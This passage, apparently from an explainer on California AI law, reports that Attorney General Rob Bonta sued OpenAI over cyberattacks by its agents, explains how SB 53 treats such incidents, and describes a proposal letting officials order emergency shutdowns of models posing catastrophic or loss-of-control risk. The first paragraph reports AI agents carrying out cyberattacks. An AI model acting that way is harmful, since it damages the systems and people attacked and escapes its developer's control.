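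In the same week, CalMatters reports, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. SB 53 penalizes missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a developer's own safety framework, but a cyberattack is not in itself a violation. The law also leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so the state can sue over the harm without relying on SB 53.

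The report's best-known proposal would let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Officials could act before a catastrophe occurred, even if the model had not crossed a threshold its developer set. The recommendations are not binding, and the state cannot issue such an order unless the legislature passes a new law.
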